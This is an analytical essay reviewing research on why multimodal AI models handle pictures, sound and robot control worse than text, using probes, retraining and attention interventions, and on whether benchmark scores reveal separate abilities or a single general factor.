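*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, attributes the delay between a model's commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, and suggests that both can probably be overcome. The evidence supports this for tasks that allow a person a minute. GPT-6.2 Astra already thinks briefly enough to finish in time at almost any plausible output rate, and recent models from two companies have become more reliable while writing less. Faster chips would shorten the remaining wait without any change to the model. Cost is a more immediate obstacle in some uses. In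 *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra steered a two-armed robot and succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two tests of picking out objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. However, the set-up needed adjustments for the delay, and each episode cost about $5.

To control walking at 50 commands per second, with 204 thinking tokens before each command, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to produce 10,200 tokens per second, a hundred times the rate assumed above. Engineers can avoid the need for this speed by dividing the work. In the robot-arm experiments, GPT-6 Astra chose where the hand should go, and conventional software calculated the joint angles.

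Greater speed alone probably wouldn't let models control robots without a separate controller. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the job. Slowness can't explain the failures in the simulator, because the robot there waited for every command.

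## Causes: evidence from inside models and from retraining

Even with unlimited time, models do worse with many pictures and sounds than with text. Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly for pictures. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a five-legged dog and says the dog has four legs. An investigation of that error would find something different under each explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction |
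|---|---|
| The encoder loses the detail | Nothing in the encoder's vectors distinguishes five legs from four |
| The language model doesn't use the detail | The vectors do distinguish them, and changing how the language model handles them improves the answer |
| Expectations override the picture | Most wrong answers give the usual number, and the model counts unfamiliar things better |
| Training contained too few such pictures | Models do better with common kinds of picture, and training on the rare kinds helps |
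| Pictures trigger less step-by-step reasoning | Answers to pictured questions are shorter, and making the model reason restores its accuracy |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, a model may fail to reason about pictures because its training rarely paired pictures with reasoning.

The evidence also varies in strength. If a model's short answers are often wrong, brevity is correlated with errors but may not cause them. An intervention, such as making the model write more, tests whether brevity causes the errors.

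### Short answers to pictured questions

Sun and colleagues tested the reasoning explanation most directly. They gave seven models questions from seven benchmarks, covering exams, school and graduate science, arithmetic, programming, scientific articles and Wikipedia. The questions came in up to five forms. They appeared entirely as text, entirely as an image, or as an image with typed instructions. In the other two forms, the model had to transcribe the image first and then solve the problem, either in the same reply or in a new request. The table shows four of the five forms for the arithmetic word problems.

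| Model | Typed | Pictured | Typed instructions, pictured question | Transcribe and solve in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 |

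The paper reports losses of more than 60 points for several models, but in the table only two of the seven models lost that much. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when everything was shown as an image, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 91 when only the question was. When everything was shown as an image, five of the seven models lost at most a fraction of a point.

Poor vision can't explain the score of 4.5%, because the same model solved almost all the problems when the instructions were also in the picture. The typed instructions were to give only the final answer between two markers, which may have led the model to skip the working. Pixtral-12B did badly even when the problems were typed, but solved three quarters of them when they were in a picture that it had to transcribe first. Skipping the working therefore happens with typed problems too.

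Answer lengths fit this account. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters for word problems given as text and 32 for those given as images. Thirty-two characters are enough for little more than the answer and its markers.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 errors into groups. To create the groups, GPT-5.2 first described 1,000 errors in free text, which produced 415 categories. It then refined these categories using more errors while a person reviewed every change, and an expert grouped the results. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors when questions were typed and 16.7% when they were shown as images. Formatting errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.

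The researchers conclude that presenting problems as pictures leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses its step-by-step working. The share of errors of each type doesn't establish this alone, because Qwen3-VL-8B made about eleven times as many errors on pictured word problems as on typed ones. A type of error that kept the same share of the total would therefore also have become about eleven times as common.

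### Training a model on its own reasoning

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention called self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output:

1. The model solves typed training questions, and the researchers save its reasoning.
2. They keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. They replace each typed question with a picture of it.
4. They train the model to write the saved solution when it sees the picture. Only a small add-on to the language model changes, and the encoder stays as it was.

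This training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictured word problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, without lowering its accuracy on typed ones. Training on word problems also improved accuracy on other questions. InternVL3-8B rose from 33.9% to 68.0% on pictured exam questions and from 59.8% to 75.2% on typed ones, so the training seems to have improved how it answers in general.

But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on exam questions instead, the gap between its typed and pictured scores on them shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, almost entirely because its typed score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its pictured score rose by less than a point.

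The language model reached 92.7% on word problems with the same encoder, which is evidence against the idea that the encoder loses the detail, at least for clear printed text. The result supports the reasoning explanation, and also the idea that the original training contained too few pictures paired with worked solutions. These two explanations are hard to separate because the retraining also gave the model practice with pictures of text. Training another copy on the same pictures with answers but no worked solutions would show how much the reasoning contributed.

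Sun and colleagues also tried changing only the encoder, which raised the pictured score to 85.3%. So a repair in one part of a model doesn't prove that the fault was there, because the change may compensate for a fault elsewhere.

The reasoning explanation probably doesn't apply to purely visual tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning helped greatly with symbols but barely helped with counting objects.

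### Probes: what the vectors contain

To find out whether a detail reaches the language model, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors. The model itself doesn't change. A basic probe for five legs against four computes

P(five legs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is the vector for an image, *w*·*x* is a weighted sum of its numbers, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe is accurate on new images, the vectors contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

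In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes at three points in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. One set of images showed mammals with four or five legs, and the other showed four or five plain rectangles. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Mammals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
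| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answers | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged mammals, although a probe could still tell most of them apart in its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But the model also did poorly with rectangles, where there was no reason to expect four, so expectations can't fully explain the errors.

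The comparison favours the probe, which learned this one distinction from about 5,600 labelled images, while the model answered without such training. The images of five-legged mammals were also edited copies of ordinary ones, so the probe may have partly detected traces of the editing, though this objection doesn't apply to the rectangles.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar pattern in other open models. Their six tasks include judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The full models performed close to chance, far below what the researchers could read directly from the encoders. They then tested three explanations:

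- The visual information might fade on its way through the language model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so it doesn't.
- The wording of the question might be at fault. Tuning extra vectors in front of the prompt helped a little, with no further benefit after the first few.
- The language model might make poor use of the information. When the researchers retrained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, retraining the language model helped most.

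The first test is correlational and the other two are interventions. *Hidden in plain sight* reports that retraining the language model also improved its attention to the image. But the encoder-only result with word problems shows that the best place to fix a fault isn't always where it originates.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on images of one to nine objects on a white background. Probes trained to predict the true number reached their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes trained to predict the model's answer. The models therefore seem to represent the right count before they produce a wrong one. Similarly, a probe on Gemma-4 12B could tell which of two voices was higher-pitched when the model's own answers were no better than chance.

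El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that probes show only correlation, so they also tried changing the vectors. If InternVL2-1B answered "four" when the correct answer was five, they pushed its internal vector away from the probe's direction for four and towards its direction for five. On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushing in random directions did not help.

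This shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model had the right count and failed to use it, because the researchers used the true number to choose the direction. Their practical remedy avoids this problem by using a probe that detects likely errors. When the probe flags an answer, the model receives a message that the answer is definitely wrong and tries again. This raised one InternVL2-4B score from 34.6% to 50.2%, but sending the same message after every answer, right or wrong, raised it to 50.9%.

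### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

The five-legged mammals come from VLMBias, a larger test in which Vo and colleagues altered familiar things such as animals, logos, flags and game boards, for example by giving an Adidas logo four stripes. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. They averaged 17.1% accuracy on the altered versions, where 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered ones. Their average on altered animals was 2.1%.

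These errors cluster as they would if the models were answering from expectation. An intervention that removed the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and lowered the share of expected answers to 35.1%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. Without the familiar setting, the models gave the usual number less often, but many of them still couldn't count correctly.

Some of the errors may also come from lost detail. The models did worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), and the car logos take up much less of the picture.

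The expectations don't have to come from text. Nearly all dogs in training pictures have four legs, so models could have learned to expect four from images. One of the tests used grids in which a single cell broke the pattern. Models often gave the number that the pattern suggested, which they couldn't have learned from text because the grids were invented.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on 16 newer models, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

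| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (best on altered images) | – | 64.6 |

The human scores are majority votes of 25 people per image, so a typical individual would probably score lower, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%. Missing parts were harder to notice than extra ones, and when an image had fewer parts than usual, models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time.

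Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images were altered. Switching on reasoning in four open models added 3.8 points. All these effects are small compared with the 42-point gap.

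Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to a point and then fell. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because models reason longest about the hardest questions. Tests that switch reasoning on and off for the same questions give better evidence that reasoning helps a little.

The two studies found different effects of model size. In VLMBias, the larger model in each of two open families gave the expected answer more often than the smaller one. In CounterCount, larger models were usually less biased, except in the Gemma-3 family. Training seems to matter more than size. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to count, scored 74.4% on the altered animals in VLMBias, while GPT-5 scored 4.8%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to count.

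### Redirecting attention and swapping vectors

If a model has the right information but underuses it, directing more attention to it should help. Alzahrani and colleagues first found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35% more attention to the relevant part of the image when it counted correctly than when it was wrong. They then increased that attention by adding a constant to the scores of the relevant tokens in selected attention heads. Adding log 2, for example, doubles their weights before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Tokens that had 10% of the attention would then have 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

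This raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. The gain is an upper estimate for the settings tested, because the researchers marked the relevant region by hand and kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Overlooking the relevant region is therefore a cause of these errors, but apparently a minor one.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers of open models often attend to the relevant region of an image even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that region improved accuracy in four model families without retraining.

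In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied where models' processing of pictures and text diverges. They gave three open models five tasks in both picture and text form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they found the circuit, the smallest set of components that reproduced most of the model's performance. The picture and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average.

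The researchers then swapped parts of the two circuits. Performance fell only slightly when they swapped the parts that process the question or produce the answer, but it fell to the level of random components when they swapped the parts that process the picture or the list. The important difference is therefore in how a model processes the content, before it deals with the question.

Image vectors become more like the vectors for the matching text as they pass through the layers, but most of this happens late, when few layers remain to use the result. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the delay matters:

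1. Run the model on a picture and save the vectors of the image tokens from a late layer.
2. Run it on the same picture again, and insert the saved vectors at an early layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and compare its answer with the original one.

Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. The same procedure usually helped less with text, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers chose the best pair of layers from many, which may overstate the gain.

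The delay could matter most for recalling facts. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that a model has to recognise the person or landmark in a picture before it can recall anything about them. But inserting vectors from later layers into earlier ones improved factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, so late recognition may not be the main obstacle.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (*Process then Retrieve*, 2026) also argue that models use images late, but their evidence is weaker. They switched off the attention heads that attended most to the image in PaliGemma-3B, a small open model. With 20 heads off, the share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about the images stayed at 68%.

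### Newer and larger models

Newer models do better on VLMBias, the original test of expectations. *SABRE* (2026) reports a score of 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 16.0% on the counting questions. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3% on *SABRE*'s new set of 600 images, which targets the weaknesses of current models. The model may have improved mainly on the kinds of alteration that had become well known.

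Expectations also matter more in some subjects than in others. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gives the following results for GPT-5 (2025).

| Subject | Original images | Altered images | Expected answer to altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| Medicine | 60.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
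| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 14.5 |

The counting results fit the expectation explanation best, because GPT-5 did well on the original images and nearly always gave the expected number for the altered ones. On medical images, it also got many of the originals wrong, so it had other difficulties there. On industrial images, it did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models keep their answer when someone alters a classic optical illusion so that the opposite answer becomes right. It lists strong expectations, low resolution, weak links between image and text, and a lack of altered pictures in training as possible reasons, but the models' answers alone can't show which is responsible.

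Looking inside a model requires its weights, which the leading companies don't publish. Researchers ran the probes and swaps described here on open models with at most 12 billion weights, and changed attention in models with at most 32 billion. El-Shangiti and colleagues altered the count in only one model, which has a billion weights. These results may not hold for frontier models, which are trained differently and perhaps designed differently.

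The reasoning explanation has already failed to generalise in one respect, because GPT-5.2 had almost no gap on fully pictured questions. Expectations are a better candidate for a lasting cause. Their effect was clear in Claude Sonnet 5, though with its reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it read the invented word "cirto" as "grito". None of these tests with altered images includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Outsiders could give those models the altered images, but only the developers can check whether a model that answers wrongly has the right count internally.

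## What scores across many models say about separate abilities

A profile may list vision, memory and reasoning separately even if they aren't separate abilities in a model, because the people who chose the tests also chose the categories, usually following a theory of human abilities such as CHC. Researchers can check these categories with factor analysis, the method behind that theory, by treating each model as a test-taker. If vision is a separate ability, models that do well on one vision test should do well on other vision tests more consistently than on tests of other abilities.

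### Four models and three tests

Suppose that four models have these scores. The figures are invented.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 40 |

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, works like this:

1. Subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by the standard deviation. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3.
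2. Compute the correlations. They are 0.80 between knowledge and mathematics, and 0.55 between vision and each of the other two.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Here it is 0.60 × knowledge + 0.60 × mathematics + 0.52 × vision. Its variance is 2.27, or 76% of the total.
4. Find the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first one. It is 0.37 × knowledge + 0.37 × mathematics − 0.85 × vision, and it accounts for another 18%.

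One general dimension explains three quarters of the differences in the models' scores. Model D is the best at both text tests but worse at vision than models B and C, and the second dimension captures that difference.

The first step also discards information, because the correlations would be the same if all four models scored 20 points lower on vision. Factor analysis only detects differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. Models can therefore have very uneven profiles even when the analysis finds a strong general factor.

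### One factor or several

The largest study of this kind used only text. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 open models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

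The researchers had expected four narrower abilities under the general one, taken from CHC theory: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor and a smaller one that combines knowledge with reading. They found this structure by trying alternatives on the same data, so it needs confirmation on new data.

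Several things could make the general factor stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired, and many of the tests have hundreds of questions, so there is less random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also similar to each other, and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor "general intelligence".

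In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 text tasks. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie all three. With so few language models, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which suggests that these two abilities are separate.

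The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such studies disagree partly because their tests don't cover enough of what AI can do. Later studies of ordinary benchmarks mostly find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance across 19 models and five text benchmarks.

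Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance, and with random scores it would often explain more than half. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

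For a profile to be useful, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities. The research group Epoch AI found only a modest difference. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories.

### Does vision separate from text?

There is less evidence on vision. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that describing pictures and answering questions about them depend mostly on one factor. Both tasks need vision and language, so that factor could be vision, language or a general ability.

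*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) tested models with tasks that psychologists use to distinguish visual abilities in people. Models' total scores correlated at 0.81 with their scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, but much more weakly with their scores on some other visual benchmarks. A model's score on one visual test may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

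Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including vision, computer use and programming. The first component explained only about half the variance. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, contrasted long practical tasks, such as operating a computer, with two vision tests and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the practical end and OpenAI's at the other, hence the title. If this dimension is real, it reflects what companies worked on rather than a split between vision and text. The analysis estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

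In newer scores, the correlation between abilities depends heavily on which models are included. Across the eight models from *Humanity's First Exam* listed earlier, reliability on mathematical and symbolic tasks has a correlation of 0.84 with reliability on vision. Without the weakest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the correlation drops to 0.52. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was ten points more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2 on symbolic tasks but 14.5 points less reliable on vision.

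The same is true of speech. In the comparison of typed and spoken conversations, the two scores correlate at 0.36 across the six models. Without Muse-Spark, which was best with text and worst with speech, the correlation would be 0.94, so text skill predicts speech skill well for the other five. Samples of six or eight models are too small to show how many separate abilities there are, but these exceptions show that skill with text doesn't guarantee skill with pictures or sound.

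*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the parts separately. It writes a model's ability as

θ = θ_base + *i* × θ_image + *t* × θ_text + *i* × *t* × θ_cross

where *i* is 1 if the question includes an image and 0 if not, and *t* does the same for text. A question with text alone draws on the base and text abilities, one with an image alone on the base and image abilities, and one with both on all four. The cross term covers skill at combining them. The formula assumes that these parts exist and add up, so fitting it doesn't prove that they are separate. They would have to predict a model's results on new questions better than one overall ability does.

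*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) summarises a language model's text scores from before any training on pictures in a few numbers. It uses these numbers and the amount of picture training to predict how the finished multimodal model will perform. The more accurate the prediction, the less that performance can depend on a visual ability that develops independently of text.

### How size alone could produce a general factor

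Unlike people, models can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. A larger model trained with more computation usually does better on almost everything, so scores on unrelated tests rise together.

Suppose that size accounts for half the variance on each of 19 tests, and that the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation of each test with size is then √0.5, and the correlation between any two tests is √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. When *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first component's share is

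(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

which comes to 10/19, or 53%. Size alone would produce a general factor slightly larger than the one in people.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured the effect of model size, counted as the number of weights, on scores in 19 reasoning tasks. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest probably reflects training, since models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

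*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families. It found one component for general ability, one for mathematics and programming, and one mainly for programming. Its method assumes that each family turns training computation into ability at its own rate. Release date also matters, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

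The number of factors also depends on how researchers treat the scores. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After adding model size and correcting for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test, Kearns found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The correction seems to be responsible for removing the dominant factor, because using it without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns instead credits the analysis that includes size.

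Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a general factor that are hard to distinguish using benchmark scores. Improving one deep ability may improve performance on every task. Or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want all of them. Scores would then still rise together, but progress on one task would do little for the others. Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive scores as slight evidence for separate work. It suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, though outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

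### CogGym: do models fail the same experiments?

Factor studies compare models with each other, while *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people. It ran 258 psychological experiments from 100 papers on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments use text, images or video and cover everyday reasoning about people, objects, causes and language.

Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident, have no correct answer, so the score measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's. The score is *R*², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and the participants'. It reaches 1 when the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly.

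The best scores, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 0.59 for text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. The researchers estimated a reliability of 0.92 to 0.95 by comparing random halves of the human participants.

They also repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, to check that faulty conversions or noisy data hadn't caused the models' low scores. The table shows how well the new participants and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the original participants, averaged over five experiments for each form.

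| Form | New participants | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Images | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Video | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| All 15 experiments | 0.84 | 0.62 |

People clearly resembled one another more than Gemini resembled them, although Gemini was the closer match in three of the 15 experiments. The values behind the video average range from 0.15 to 0.90.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, tended to match people poorly on the same experiments. Wu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes largely from the task rather than the individual model. Similar designs and training data could explain the overlap. Some experiments may also have noisier human data, which would lower both models' scores, although the comparison excludes the experiments with the least certain results.

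Gemini's scores varied widely within broad topics such as physical reasoning and moral judgement, and sometimes between experiments in the same paper. The topic was therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do, which is evidence against treating "physical reasoning" as a single ability with a single score.

Answers that differ from people's lower the *R*², but they don't always show a lack of ability. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of people thought so, but three leading models said yes every time because all the numbers are odd, which is a reasonable rule. In another experiment, participants had to recognise an object under a cloth. 
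It was a bicycle, as 97% of people saw, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, which does show a lack of ability.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people, for example speakers of different languages. They require measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. In a simple factor model, the score is

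score = *a* + *b* × ability + remainder

Here *a* is the score expected at an ability of zero, and *b* is how much the score rises with ability. A comparison between people and models is fair only if *a* and *b* are the same for both groups.

This can fail in several ways. A model that can reread typed digits gets a higher *a* on a memory test than a person who hears them once. A model that can't identify pictures gets a lower *a* on a memory test that uses them. If a model has memorised the questions, *b* may be close to zero because its score no longer depends on the ability.

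Testing for invariance would require giving the same tests to many people and many models, and checking whether the tests group together in the same way. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model is only weak evidence that they group differently, because the tests were AI benchmarks that the researchers had sorted into human abilities based on the benchmarks' descriptions. The three knowledge scores also correlated with each other at 0.98 or higher, so they were nearly duplicates.

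Memorisation, or contamination, is easier to investigate. Wu and colleagues showed models without internet access the materials from 175 of their experiments and asked which study each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them. But its recall of titles was not clearly related to how closely its answers matched people's. A model could still have learned a study's results without learning its title.

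Human tests also leave out much of what everyone can do, because a question that every adult gets right doesn't help distinguish between people. Hardly any adult would say that a clearly visible five-legged dog has four legs, so makers of intelligence tests have no reason to ask how many it has. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Benchmarks built from models' failures fill some of these gaps, but they make models look worse than they are on ordinary tasks.

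Hendrycks and colleagues defend the use of human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the best-tested account of what it consists of. They prefer tests of narrow abilities to general tasks because a model may solve a general task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. They also test things that almost every adult knows, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. This partly answers the complaint about omissions, though they still had to think of each omission themselves.

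A test that doesn't measure the same ability in models as in people can still be useful if it predicts how models will do on other tests. The human vision tests correlate with MMMU-Pro, which supports using them to compare models with each other. But claiming that a model has the spatial ability of the average person requires measurement invariance, which this correlation doesn't establish.

### Does "uneven" only mean "unlike people"?

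Most profiles measure models against people, so a model looks uneven when its strengths differ from ours. We could equally set the average model at zero and measure people against it. A person would then score far above the average model at following a cable through a tangle, and far below it at answering questions about a million words after a minute of reading. On this view, neither profile is naturally even, and a task is called easy only because people find it easy.

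The argument holds for comparisons between different tasks, because without a reference group we can't tell whether 80% on a vision test is better or worse than 60% on a mathematics test. But some unevenness can be measured without comparing models to people. Muse-Spark's gap between text and speech, for example, comes from testing one model on the same conversations with the same grading scheme.

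A common defence of the human scale is that most jobs were designed for people. A receptionist has to hear a name, find it on a screen, remember a request and answer within a few seconds. Suppose a job has four steps, each needing a different ability, and errors are independent. An uneven model succeeds 99% of the time on three of the steps and 50% on the other. An even model succeeds about 87% of the time on every step, which gives it the same average. The last column shows what happens when a person or specialist program that never fails takes over the uneven model's weak step, or any one of the even model's steps.

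| Model | Completes the job alone | Completes it with help on one step |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 49% | 97% |
| Even | 57% | 65% |

The uneven model is worse alone but far better with help. Unevenness is therefore a serious handicap in work that can't be divided, such as a live conversation, but a much smaller one where a tool can cover the weakness, as when conventional software calculated a robot's joint angles for GPT-6 Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation. To predict it, researchers have to test models on the work itself, with the tools and colleagues they would have on the job.
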